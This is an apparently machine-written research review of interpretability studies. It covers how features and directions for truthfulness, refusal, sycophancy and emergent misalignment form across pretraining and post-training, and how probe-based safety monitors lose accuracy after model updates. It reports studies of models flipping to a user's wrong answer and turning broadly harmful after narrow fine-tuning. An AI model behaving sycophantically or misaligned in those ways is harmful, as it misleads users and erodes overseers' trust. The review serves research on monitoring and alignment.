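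The length of the SAE's training also affects which features it finds. Lim and colleagues measured how reproducible features were as SAEs trained on more text, while the language model stayed the same. Excluding features that recurred in only one of the two other runs, 15 percent were stable after 50 million tokens and 76 percent after a billion. If an early checkpoint's features are harder to learn than a late one's, an SAE trained on the same amount of text could miss them, and they would wrongly appear to be absent.

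An independent probe can help distinguish the cases. In Pythia-6.9B, He and colleagues could use a probe to read whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural almost perfectly by step 512, while the model's choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance. Most of the crosscoder's new features for the same model began to form only around step 1,000. The probe and crosscoder results come from different layers and are only one checkpoint apart, so the gap may not be real. Still, a concept can be linearly readable before a dictionary has a separate feature for it.

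### From presence to effect

Even if a feature is clearly present, the model may not use it. Ge and colleagues therefore estimated how much each feature contributed to three tasks in Pythia-160M: choosing the right verb form, continuing repeated sequences and working out who received something in a short story. For verb forms, they compared each sentence with a version in which the subject's number was different:

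attribution = ( z in the original − z in the altered version ) × ∂m/∂z

Here z is the feature's activation and m is how strongly the model prefers the right answer. If a feature for plural nouns has an activation of 2 for "The teachers near the desk" and 0 for "The teacher near the desk", and each unit raises the preference for "are" by 0.6, its attribution is 1.2. The formula assumes the effect is linear, so the team averaged the derivative over ten points between the two activations.

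In sentences like this one, features for plural nouns came first. Features that mark the phrase between the subject and the verb, or the end of that phrase, came later, and the most important feature changed several times during training. Removing the top few dozen features disrupted the verb task, and keeping only those features largely preserved performance. Random features had far less effect. Removing the top features also hurt performance on the story task, but those features weren't enough on their own.

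Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, built a similar estimate into a measure for comparing checkpoints. The indirect effect (IE) of a feature is the change in

log p(wrong answer) − log p(right answer)

when a researcher sets the feature to zero. A positive IE means that the feature was helping. The relative indirect effect is then

RelIE = |IE at checkpoint 2| / ( |IE at checkpoint 1| + |IE at checkpoint 2| )

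The feature from the earlier example had a relative decoder norm of 0.8. If its IE is 0.3 at the early checkpoint and 0.1 at the late one, its RelIE is 0.25. It is stronger in the late model but has a larger effect in the early one. RelIE ignores the sign of the effect, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and hurts equally at the other would score 0.5, as if it had the same role at both.

The team trained crosscoders on Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models of about a billion parameters, usually comparing three checkpoints at a time. Pythia's accuracy at matching verbs to subjects rose from about 50 percent at 128 million tokens to above 90 percent at 4 billion, then stayed flat. The features behind it kept changing, as the shares of some features' effects show:

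| Feature responds to | 1B tokens | 4B tokens | 286B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| the singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for specific words and word pieces gave way to broader grammatical ones, even after accuracy had leveled off.

These shares are less exact than they look. The team approximated the effects with gradients, which they note don't strictly guarantee a causal relationship, and people judged what each feature responds to. The team also found features from early checkpoints harder to interpret. This may partly explain the apparent shift from narrow to broad features, because people can't recognize an early feature as abstract if its examples look random.

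### An early scaffold

A feature that forms early could matter more if later features build on it. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, claim to have found a group of such features in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They trained separate SAEs at seven checkpoints and four layers, then matched features between checkpoints if they were active on largely the same tokens. About 50 features in each model, which they call the carrier scaffold, stayed stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. By step 1,000, 73 percent of these features were present in Pythia-160M and 59 percent in Pythia-410M.

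To test whether the scaffold matters, they removed all of its features at once and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose. For comparison, they also removed a similar number of features that were about as broad but less persistent and, separately, a similar number of narrow features.

| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | +0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | +0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
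| Broad but less persistent | +0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | +0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Narrow | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | +0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In the larger model, the scaffold clearly matters more than the less persistent features. In the smaller model, their 95 percent intervals overlap, so the benefit of persistence is uncertain. The team reports that the scaffold's effect in the smaller model is about 91 times that of the narrow features, but this ratio means little because the narrow features' effect is indistinguishable from zero. In the larger model, the narrow features mattered more than the broad, less persistent ones, so the ranking doesn't hold across model sizes.

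Stecher and colleagues also report that most of the scaffold's effect comes from features that track the boundaries between bytes, not from features with a recognizable meaning. About a third of the scaffold's features were already weakly active at step 0, so training partly strengthened patterns from the random weights. The last layer of Pythia-160M contributed no scaffold features, which they attribute to a failure at that layer.

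A feature's activity at step 1,000 predicted whether it would join the scaffold, with an AUROC of about 0.8. The best predictors included how broadly the feature was active. This might mean that broad features form a foundation, or just that they are easier to match between separately trained SAEs.

Very large activations cause a further problem for studies that measure a feature's importance by removing it. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 93 percent or more of the variance in the middle layers of several Pythia models lies along a single direction. An SAE can reconstruct this direction in many ways. Suppose it has to produce (10, 0). It can use one feature with the direction (1, 0) and an activation of 10, or two features with the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) and activations of 6.25 each. In the second case, the unwanted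 parts, 3.75 and −3.75, cancel. Removing either feature leaves (5, 3.75) or (5, −3.75), a large error even though neither feature represents a concept.

Limiting only the number of active features does not favor one SAE solution over another, so each training run finds a different one. In Pythia-160M, 1.4B and 6.9B, only 9 to 10 percent of the 50 most important features recurred in another run, a far smaller share than in the dictionary as a whole. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back afterward, at least 73 percent of the top 50 recurred in the affected models.

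Stecher and colleagues used this type of SAE. Their scaffold could include features that jointly rebuild the dominant direction, because such features might be active on the same tokens at every checkpoint even if their directions aren't reproducible. Repeating the removal test without that direction would show whether it does. Ge and colleagues used a different penalty, but it levels off for large activations, so it may not favor the simpler solution either.

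The dominant direction also inflates variance explained, a common measure of a dictionary's quality. In Pythia-160M, this direction accounts for 93.4 percent of the variance. If an SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly and explains 99 percent of the total variance, the unexplained 1 percent comes from the other 6.6 percent. About 15 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction is then unexplained, and that could easily include a feature for harm.

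### Grammar and topics, but not yet harm or AI identity

None of these studies specifically looked for features of harm, deception or AI identity. Bayazit and colleagues selected features by their effect on grammar, and Ge and colleagues tested theirs on grammar, repetition and names. The scaffold consists of features for byte boundaries, word forms and the structure of discourse. Work by He and colleagues showed that the readout comes to separate broad word categories, such as nouns for animals. The closest feature to a moral concept is one that Sawmya and colleagues labeled "Ethical and Philosophical Concepts", but it shows only that the model recognizes an exam subject, not that the model distinguishes right from wrong. The timing of this feature's emergence also depends on a dictionary from the final checkpoint.

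The methods make such features hard to find even if they exist. Stecher and colleagues count a feature only if it is active on at least 0.5 percent of tokens, which would exclude most features specific to deception. Bayazit and colleagues trained their Pythia crosscoders on 400 million tokens from the Pile. At the rate Šekrst measured, the phrase "I am an AI" would occur about 0.1 times in that many tokens. The crosscoders might still learn a feature for robots or computers, but they would have almost no examples of an AI describing itself.

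Pythia is also poorly suited to following a feature from pretraining into a tuned assistant, because its suite has no tuned versions. OLMo 3 has them, but its public checkpoints skip from step 0 to step 1,000 and may miss the earliest features. Researchers have used crosscoders to compare base models with their chat-tuned versions, and they could add a mid-pretraining checkpoint to such a comparison. Compute is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since Bayazit and colleagues needed roughly 12 hours on one A100 to cover three checkpoints of a 1B model, although a 7B model would take longer.

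The crosscoder's training text would have to include enough harmful requests, deceptive dialogue and conversations with AI systems for it to learn features for honesty, harm and AI identity. Researchers could then compare harmful prompts with harmless versions of the same structure to find candidate features that respond to more than phrasing. To measure RelIE, they would need a task that the base model can already do and that has a one-word answer, such as judging whether a request could cause harm. They should keep only features that recur across several crosscoder seeds, and fit a separate probe at each checkpoint to check when each feature emerges. A harm feature that affected both the base model's answers and the Instruct model's would be much stronger evidence of continuity than similar probe accuracy before and after tuning.

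## Truthfulness and refusal directions before and after post-training

A developer who has found a direction for a concept in a base model would like to keep using it after post-training. Persona vectors from the OLMo 3 base model still steered the Instruct model, though less strongly than the Instruct model's own vectors, and OLMo 3's harmfulness directions changed most between the base model and SFT. How much a direction changes also depends on the concept. In the models that researchers have compared most closely, the direction for true statements is nearly the same before and after post-training, while the direction for refusing requests is very different.

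### Why similarity and transfer can disagree

Researchers can test in two ways whether a base model's direction is still the right one after post-training. They can compute the direction separately in the base and tuned models and take the cosine similarity between the two. Or they can use the base model's direction to read or steer the tuned model, which tests forward transfer.

In the invented example below, each activation has two numbers, and the tuned direction is the difference between the tuned model's mean activations on true and false statements.

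| Directions | Base direction | Tuned model, true | Tuned model, false | Tuned direction | Cosine | AUROC of base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far apart | (1, 0) | (1, 9), (1, 11) | (−1, 0), (−1, 2) | (2, 9) | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Close together | (9, 4) | (5, 20), (5, −20) | (−5, 20), (−5, −20) | (10, 0) | 0.91 | 0.75 |

In the top row, tuning has added a large difference in the second number, which turns the tuned direction away from the base direction. The old difference in the first number remains, so the base direction still separates the statements perfectly. In the bottom row, the directions are close, but the second number varies widely for reasons unrelated to truth. The base direction gives that number some weight, so it puts one of the four pairs in the wrong order.

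Steering along a direction can fail even when a probe can detect the concept along it. If the tuned model in the top row bases its answers only on the second number, adding any multiple of (1, 0) leaves the answers unchanged.

### Truthfulness carries over

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, ran both tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared each base model with its official Instruct version and with a version whose only post-training was SFT on the public Tülu dataset. For the truthfulness test, they used six sets of simple statements about cities, Spanish words, inventors, animals, chemical elements and general science. Using five sets at a time, they computed a difference-in-means direction at the last token of each statement and tested it on the sixth set.

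In Llama, the directions from the base, SFT and Instruct models had high cosine similarities. To test steering, the team asked each model to label statements as TRUE or FALSE and tried to flip its answers. For false statements, they measured

effect = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

where P is the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE. If steering raises P from −0.8 to 0.7, the effect is 1.5/1.8, or 0.83, which means that it achieved 83 percent of the largest possible change. They used the mirror image of this formula for true statements. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

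| Test set | Accuracy, own probe | Accuracy, base probe | Steering effect, own direction | Steering effect, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animals | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Elements | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Science facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

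The base model's direction worked about as well as the Instruct model's own for both reading and steering. Its accuracy averaged 90 percent on the base model and 93 percent on the Instruct model, with most of the gain coming from the statements about cities. Post-training seems to have made true and false statements easier to separate along a direction that already existed.

The results for Mistral Instruct were similar. The team dropped Mistral's SFT version from the probe tests because it performed no better than guessing on these datasets, so the results exclude a tuned model whose truth signal may have been damaged. They also don't report steering with a random vector as a control. Because the models only had to label statements, the experiment doesn't show that steering along the same direction would make an assistant more truthful in conversation.

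### Refusal mostly doesn't

Du and colleagues computed the refusal direction as the difference in means between 128 harmful requests from AdvBench and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca. They added models from two more families, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B. In Llama, the base model's refusal direction had very low cosine similarity with those of both tuned versions.

They then added the directions to the models' activations on 100 harmless requests and counted replies that began with a phrase such as "I can't" or "I am sorry".

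| Model being steered | Refusals without steering | With its own direction | With the base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 1% | 59% | (same) |
| Llama 3.1 8B SFT | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 2% | 75% | 9% |

The Llama SFT model does show good transfer despite low similarity. The base model's direction made it refuse 85 percent of harmless requests, compared with 59 percent for the base model itself. The team suggests that SFT made the model quick to refuse and that DPO later reduced this tendency in the Instruct model. But different developers tuned the SFT and Instruct models separately from the same base model, using different data, so the gap between the SFT model's 85 percent and Instruct's 8 percent can't be attributed to DPO.

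The SFT model's direction made the Instruct model refuse 98 percent of harmless requests. Two separate rounds of post-training therefore seem to have produced refusal mechanisms that are more similar to each other than to anything in the base model.

The team also tested whether the base model's direction could reduce refusals of harmful requests. It had little effect in Llama and Gemma, but in Qwen, the smallest model, it worked nearly as well as the tuned model's own direction. Their conclusion that forward transfer is limited therefore holds less clearly for Qwen.

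Some of the difference may come from the method. For each model, the team picked the layer and token where the direction worked best. In the Llama base model, this was the fourth token from the end, which is probably the end of the request in their prompt format. In Llama Instruct, it was the last token of the chat template. Zhao and colleagues computed their harmfulness and refusal directions at these two positions, respectively, so the Llama comparison may be between a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. However, the team used the same layer and token before and after tuning in Qwen and Gemma, and the base direction still produced far fewer refusals of harmless requests than the tuned model's direction did.

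The team also added the vectors without rescaling them, so the base model's vector may have had a weaker effect just because it was shorter. The difference in length can't explain the weak results on harmful requests in Llama and Gemma, since that test depends only on a vector's direction.

### A changed direction or a missing one

Low similarity could mean that post-training rotated an existing refusal direction or that the base model had none. A difference in means always gives a vector, but in a base model that rarely refuses, that vector may only represent how harmful requests differ from harmless ones.

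The Llama base model refused 21 percent of harmful requests, and its refusal direction induced refusals. Refusal may be weaker in other base models. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, compared the released stages of OLMo 2 1B. The base checkpoint showed little refusal behavior and had no working refusal direction under the estimator used, whereas the SFT checkpoint had one. This comparison doesn't isolate the causal effect of any single training stage.

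*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) left refusal out of its tests on four base models because they don't refuse reliably. Its probes for TruthfulQA and sentiment transferred between base models and their instruction-tuned versions, but only after the study fitted a map between the two models' activations using prompts from the same tasks. Transfer through a fitted map is weaker evidence of continuity than a direction that works unchanged in both models.

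The refusal direction also depends on the post-training method. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) applied three methods to Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. Each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those produced by the other two methods. A developer therefore can't assume that a refusal direction found in one tuned version of a model will apply to another, even if both started from the same weights.

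### Where in the prompt the direction comes from

Du and colleagues measure truth at the end of a statement but refusal mostly where the answer begins. Their comparison of the two concepts therefore partly compares two positions in the prompt, and post-training appears to change the model's activations at those positions to different degrees.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared models before and after post-training with centered kernel alignment, an index that equals 1 when two models arrange the same inputs in the same way. For OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus, the index was between 0.97 and 0.999 over the tokens of a text, but the medians were 0.65 to 0.85 at the position where the answer forms. The index overestimates similarity on samples of this size, so the difference between the positions is more informative than the values themselves.

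Laubrock then swapped activations between checkpoints to find out which positions affect the answer. The models had to judge whether a person or an AI had written German textbook summaries. Converted to AUROC, the Apertus base model scored about 0.62 and the SFT model 0.49. Copying the base model's activations for the summary into the SFT model's middle layers left it near chance, at 0.47. Copying the activations for the question that followed the summary instead restored it to 0.61. In the lower layers of Apertus, the activations for the summary accounted for part of the difference, so SFT also somewhat changed how the model processed the text.

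Linear probes could tell true negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China," from false ones almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered poorly on these statements, and post-training corrected their answers. In these models, the information about truth was available before post-training, which mainly changed how the models used it.

The wording around a statement can also change the truth direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained truth probes on the same tasks with and without an instruction to judge whether a statement is correct. For factual statements, the two directions were almost at right angles in the early and middle layers, even though the model's weights hadn't changed. If a researcher gives the base model plain text and the tuned model a prompt with instructions, the cosine similarity between their truth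 directions can be low just because the prompts differ.

Some concepts fall between truthfulness and refusal in how much post-training changes their directions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for a direction that separates test prompts from ordinary ones in OLMo models. The base model's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.72 with the post-trained ones at 7B and 0.83 at 32B. The SFT, DPO and Think models' directions had similarities of at least 0.998 with one another, so nearly all of the change had happened by the end of SFT. Although the direction was stable after SFT, the probe's score was a poor predictor of whether even the Think models mentioned being tested, with a correlation of at most 0.15.

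### Information held in context across the OLMo 2 stages

A newly fitted probe can also become more accurate during post-training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* reports an experiment in which OLMo 2 7B read lists pairing names with tasks, followed by distracting text and a question about one of the names. At each training stage, the team measured how accurately a probe could identify the right task and how often the model failed to name it.

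| OLMo 2 7B stage | Failures in 400 trials | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 194 | 0.787 |
| SFT | 58 | 0.953 |
| DPO | 49 | about the same as after SFT |
| Instruct | 48 | about the same as after SFT |

Nearly all of the improvement came at SFT, but the team warns that this doesn't show which stage formed the representation. SFT may have created some of it, or the base model may already have held the information at another token or layer, and SFT made it available at the end of the question, where the probe reads it. Fitting probes at every token and layer of the base model would help distinguish these explanations. The raw results behind the table aren't in the public release, so other researchers can't yet check the figures.

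The same study measured probe accuracy while OLMo 3 7B went through reinforcement learning on code. Accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 for a probe fitted to the base model and then left unchanged, but only to 0.792 for a probe refitted at each checkpoint. Refitting therefore recovered about half of the drop in accuracy, though the results don't show how much of the rest was due to the model losing information.

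### What this means for monitoring

Developers can use probes as monitors that flag harmful requests or private data while a model is running. After post-training, a truth probe trained on the base model may still work, while a refusal probe may fail. Developers therefore have to retest each probe on the tuned model, using the prompt format and token position that the monitor will use.

Later, smaller updates can also worsen a probe's performance. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes to two instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then updated the models without refitting the probes. After fine-tuning with small sets of added weights, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54 percent of cases. After quantization, which stores the weights with less precision, it fell by that much in only 1 to 3 percent of cases.

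| Monitor | Cases with a large drop, all updates | Median change in AUROC | Median change in detections at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | 57% | −0.089 | −7 points |
| Harmfulness | 36% | −0.024 | −10 points |
| High-stakes situations | 21% | −0.014 | −12 points |
| Refusal or compliance | 8% | −0.005 | −3 points |

The refusal monitor was the most stable. This seems to contradict the results of Du and colleagues, but these models could already refuse before the update. The monitor was also tested on unsafe requests and safe ones that resemble them, so it may have detected harmfulness rather than the decision to refuse.

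AUROC alone can overstate how well a monitor works. For harmfulness, the median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but the share of harmful requests the monitor caught at a 1 percent false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points. Developers should therefore also test a monitor at the false-alarm rate it will have in use.

Most of the affected monitors were easy to repair. Retraining a probe on the updated model recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost AUROC. Duan also ran the same unlabeled texts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by a fairly lenient standard. A monitor counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or reached an AUROC above 0.70.

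Such a map can only restore a distinction the old probe could already make, so if a base model has no refusal direction, developers have to fit the refusal monitor on the tuned model.

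## Predicting tuned behavior from base-model activations: sycophancy and emergent misalignment

Once a tuned model exists, a developer can test whether a probe trained before tuning still works on it. Predicting the tuned model's behavior in advance is harder, because researchers must rely on measurements taken before that behavior can be observed. Base-model activations add information only if they predict the behavior better than simpler methods do, such as using the base model's own answers or the fine-tuning data alone.

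Several studies from 2026 come close to this test, though each falls short in a different way.

### Sycophancy with borrowed labels

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how easily a misleading cue changes a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. In the case closest to ordinary sycophancy, the user says they have come to believe a particular wrong answer. Other cues include an irrelevant fact, worked examples with wrong answers, and a made-up earlier reply from the model itself. A question counts as flipped if the model answers it correctly without the cue but gives the cue's wrong answer with it. It counts as resisted if the model is right both times.

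Four of the five base models almost never flipped:

| Model family | Flips, base model | Flips, Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

These counts may exaggerate the difference, because a model can flip only on questions it answers correctly without the cue, and the base models may have had fewer of those.

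Eleven flips are too few to compute a direction from, so the team used labels from the Instruct models. They gave each base model the same prompts, recorded its activations at the last token, and took the difference in mean activation between prompts on which the Instruct model flipped and those on which it resisted. They then tested the direction on questions from a held-out benchmark.

The Instruct model might flip mostly on harder questions, and a probe could pick up difficulty without registering the cue. To check this, the team repeated the procedure with the cue removed from every prompt and computed

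cue gap = AUROC with the cue − AUROC without the cue

The table shows averages over the four families other than Qwen.

| Cue | Instruct model | Base model, with cue | Base model, without cue | Cue gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| Irrelevant fact | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Examples with wrong answers | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
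| Examples with a misleading pattern | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Made-up earlier reply | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.53 | −0.02 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that tuning amplifies the signal three- to fivefold. They compare the base models' cue gap with how much the Instruct models' directions outperform random ones, so only the base figure has the effect of question difficulty subtracted. If we measure both from chance (0.5), the averages in the table are 0.07 for the base models and 0.25 for the Instruct models, a factor of 3.6, so the claim roughly holds on average. But for prompts with a user's suggestion, the figures are 0.20 and 0.33, a factor of less than two. The base models' activations already separate these prompts fairly well, even though the models rarely follow the suggestion.

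The probe thus seems to be a better predictor than the base model's final answers, which are nearly always the same with and without the cue. A fairer comparison would use the probabilities behind those answers. Even when the cue doesn't change the base model's answer, it may raise the probability of the suggested letter, and this shift might predict the Instruct model's flips just as well as the probe. The team recorded the scores of all the answer letters, so they could make this comparison.

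The probe's labels come from the tuned model whose behavior it is supposed to predict, so the result isn't a forecast. Researchers could make a forecast using two assistants that different developers tuned from the same base model. They would train the probe on the base model's activations, with the first assistant's flips as labels, then predict the second assistant's flips before running that assistant.

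Qwen2.5 is an exception, since its base model flipped more often than its Instruct model. Its developers used earlier Instruct models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it, which may have made the base model behave more like an assistant. But its cue gap was −0.03, not significantly different from zero. So a base model that often gives in doesn't necessarily show which prompts its tuned version will give in on.

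For OLMo 2, the team also tested the stages between the base and final models. The flip rate rose from 5.3 percent in the base model to 57.7 percent after SFT. The directions after SFT had a mean cosine similarity of 0.83 with the final ones. By comparison, the base-model directions in the four families had similarities of only 0.04 to 0.10 with those from the Instruct models. Most of the change in OLMo 2 evidently happened during SFT, though this is only one series of models.

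A base model's activations don't depend on the data later used for SFT. On their own, they might help predict which prompts a tuned model will give in on, but they can't show whether one dataset will raise the flip rate more than another.

### Emergent misalignment, question by question

The choice of data matters especially for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes misbehavior on unrelated questions. The size of the effect can vary with the prompt format. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 coding model on insecure code. Its answers about making money quickly averaged 74 out of 100 for harmlessness in one prompt format and 97 in another.

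They tried to predict these differences from activations recorded before the fine-tuning. For each test question *i*, they took the activation a(*i*) at the last layer and measured how strongly it points along each of 150 random directions d(*j*):

x(*i*, *j*) = (a(*i*) · d(*j*))²

They then used Lasso regression, which predicts the later harmlessness score as a weighted sum of these 150 numbers. It chooses the weights β to minimize

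Σ (actual score − predicted score)² + λ Σ |β(*j*)|

The second term sets many of the weights to zero, which makes the regression less likely to fit accidental patterns. The team measured accuracy on questions they had left out of the fit:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the regression) / (squared error of always predicting the mean)

| Fine-tuning data | Test questions | R² from base model | R² from Instruct model |
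|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 1,414 everyday questions | 0.41 to 0.44 | 0.39 to 0.44 |
| Risky financial advice | 320 harm-related questions | 0.46 to 0.48 | 0.49 to 0.52 |
| Insecure code | 320 harm-related questions | 0.27 to 0.32 | 0.22 to 0.38 |

Each range covers two ways of reading the prompt, at its last token and averaged over all its tokens.

An R² of 0.44 means the typical error shrinks by only about a quarter, since √(1 − 0.44) is about 0.75. For the everyday questions, it fell from about 26 points to 20. The regression still did far better than chance. In 200 repetitions with shuffled scores, no regression did as well.

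The base model's own answers predicted the fine-tuned models' behavior less well than its activations did. The answers' harmlessness scores had an average correlation of about 0.30 with those of the fine-tuned models, which corresponds to an R² of 0.09. The comparison is approximate because that average covers more fine-tuned models than the regressions do, but the activations seem to contain predictive information that the answers don't.

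Zhang and colleagues didn't test a predictor that uses only the text of the questions. A question that invites a harmful answer will probably get a lower score than one about cooking, and a classifier that counts words might predict this difference too. The base and Instruct models' activations predicted the scores about equally well, as we would expect if the regression mostly relied on a question's topic. Repeating the regression with activations from a randomly initialized model would show how much of its accuracy comes from the words alone.

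The regression also needs the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions. A developer could therefore use it only after fine-tuning the model, to fill in missing scores once the outcome is known. A stricter test would fit the regression to a model fine-tuned on financial advice and apply it to one fine-tuned on medical advice. The predictions would probably be less accurate, because the pattern of scores across questions differed between fine-tuning datasets.

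Another of the team's measures uses the fine-tuning data. They calculated how much of each test prompt's activation, before fine-tuning, lay along the 128 main directions in which the fine-tuning prompts' activations varied. The greater this overlap, the more closely the test prompt's activation shift after fine-tuning matched that of the fine-tuning prompts. At the last token in layer 32, the overlap explained 84 percent of the variation in this similarity, compared with 3 percent for random directions. At the last layer, it explained only 26 percent. The overlap is therefore linked to later changes in activations, but the team didn't show that prompts with more overlap get more harmful answers.

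In most cases, models became more misaligned as fine-tuning lowered their loss on the narrow data, and changing the learning-rate schedule made little difference at a given loss. All the activation results come from 32-billion-parameter Qwen models.

### Forecasts from the data

You can't always tell from reading a dataset whether training on it will cause broad misbehavior. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, even training on highly upvoted answers to chemistry questions caused some broad misbehavior. But a systematic reading can predict a good deal, so it is a baseline that activation measurements would have to beat.

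Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a benchmark from 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as sycophancy and deception. The task is to predict whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a given failure more common. They measured each failure with 200 multiple-choice questions and counted an increase only if it was statistically significant and larger than the model's usual drift after fine-tuning on harmless data. The models were mostly finished assistants such as GPT-4.1, so the benchmark covers further fine-tuning, not the step from base model to assistant.

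Their forecaster combines four numbers in a logistic regression:

- how often the failure appeared in other fine-tuning runs
- how consistently the dataset pushes toward that failure, as judged by a language model that samples and searches the data
- how strongly the dataset pushes toward any of the failures
- how often the target model already gives the misaligned answer before fine-tuning

The regression, fitted to runs with 12 weaker models, reached an AUROC of 0.801 on runs with five stronger models and datasets it hadn't seen. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), was 0.134. Because 22 percent of the test cases showed an increase, always predicting 22 percent would score 0.173. Frontier language models that predicted the outcome directly reached AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.65.

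The dataset mattered more than the model or the kind of failure. This is partly because ten of the datasets deliberately contain a failure and six contain only checked factual answers. The model might matter more if a developer were choosing between similar datasets.

The target model's own answers, used alone, were a poor predictor, with an AUROC of 0.410. Models that already chose the misaligned answer often were slightly less likely to show an increase, perhaps because the benchmark counts only increases and these models had less room to get worse. A model's earlier behavior may still be related to how often it fails after fine-tuning.

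Chen and colleagues didn't use activations, which developers of closed models don't release. For the open models in the benchmark, researchers could add a probe score to the four numbers. If this raised the AUROC on unseen models and datasets, the activations would contain information that neither the data nor the model's answers provide.

Another weakness is the outcome measure, since forecasts that predict multiple-choice answers well may not predict how a model behaves in use. The team used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from a public chat dataset before fine-tuning. On the multiple-choice questions, this reduced misalignment compared with no filtering in all four models they tested. But in an audit of GPT-4.1 with open-ended conversations, the benefit was within the margin of error.

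### Simulating fine-tuning with averaged activations

Another approach combines the data with the model's activations. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, run every training example through the model before fine-tuning and average the activations at the last token, which gives one vector for each layer. They then add these vectors to the model's activations while it answers test questions:

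h(*l*) → h(*l*) + α · (average activation of the training data at layer *l*)

If the model's answers change, the change is treated as a prediction of what fine-tuning would do. The method resembles steering, except that the vector is a plain average rather than a difference between two classes.

They tested it on datasets that look harmless but make a model favor a particular target (an animal, place or politician). People and language models had screened the examples for obvious connections to the target. The table shows the percentage of the time Qwen3 14B named the target as its favorite.

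| Target | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| UK | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |

The predictions for pandas and the UK are close. The method predicted an increase for Reagan but greatly underestimated its size. It also predicted an increase for New York City, but fine-tuning nearly eliminated that preference.

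The choice of α makes even the good predictions hard to interpret. The team tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. If "best" means the highest rate, the method can't predict a decrease, because α = 0 always gives the original rate. If it means the rate closest to the true outcome, they needed to know that outcome in advance. Choosing α on some datasets and testing it on others would avoid both problems. Random vectors lowered the rates to below 2 percent, so an arbitrary disturbance doesn't explain the increases.

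The team also predicted how often Qwen3 14B would comply with attacks designed to get unsafe answers. The model complied 40.75 percent of the time before fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | After fine-tuning | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | 47.85% | 45.05% |
| Insecure code | 45.40% | 44.85% |
| Harmless instructions, no safety topics | 44.85% | 52.10% |
| Harmless instructions, with safety topics | 41.85% | 47.25% |

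The method correctly predicted an increase for all four datasets and ranked the two datasets in each pair correctly. But it ranked both instruction datasets above both code datasets, when the reverse was true. A developer who used it to choose the safest of the four would have picked the insecure code, which was the second worst. Secure code raised the rate more than insecure code did, so this isn't a clear case of emergent misalignment.

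The method takes about 450 seconds of GPU time for Qwen3 14B, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 for fine-tuning. This advantage would matter more if Wang and colleagues showed that the method works with a fixed α.

### Retrospective evidence and single runs
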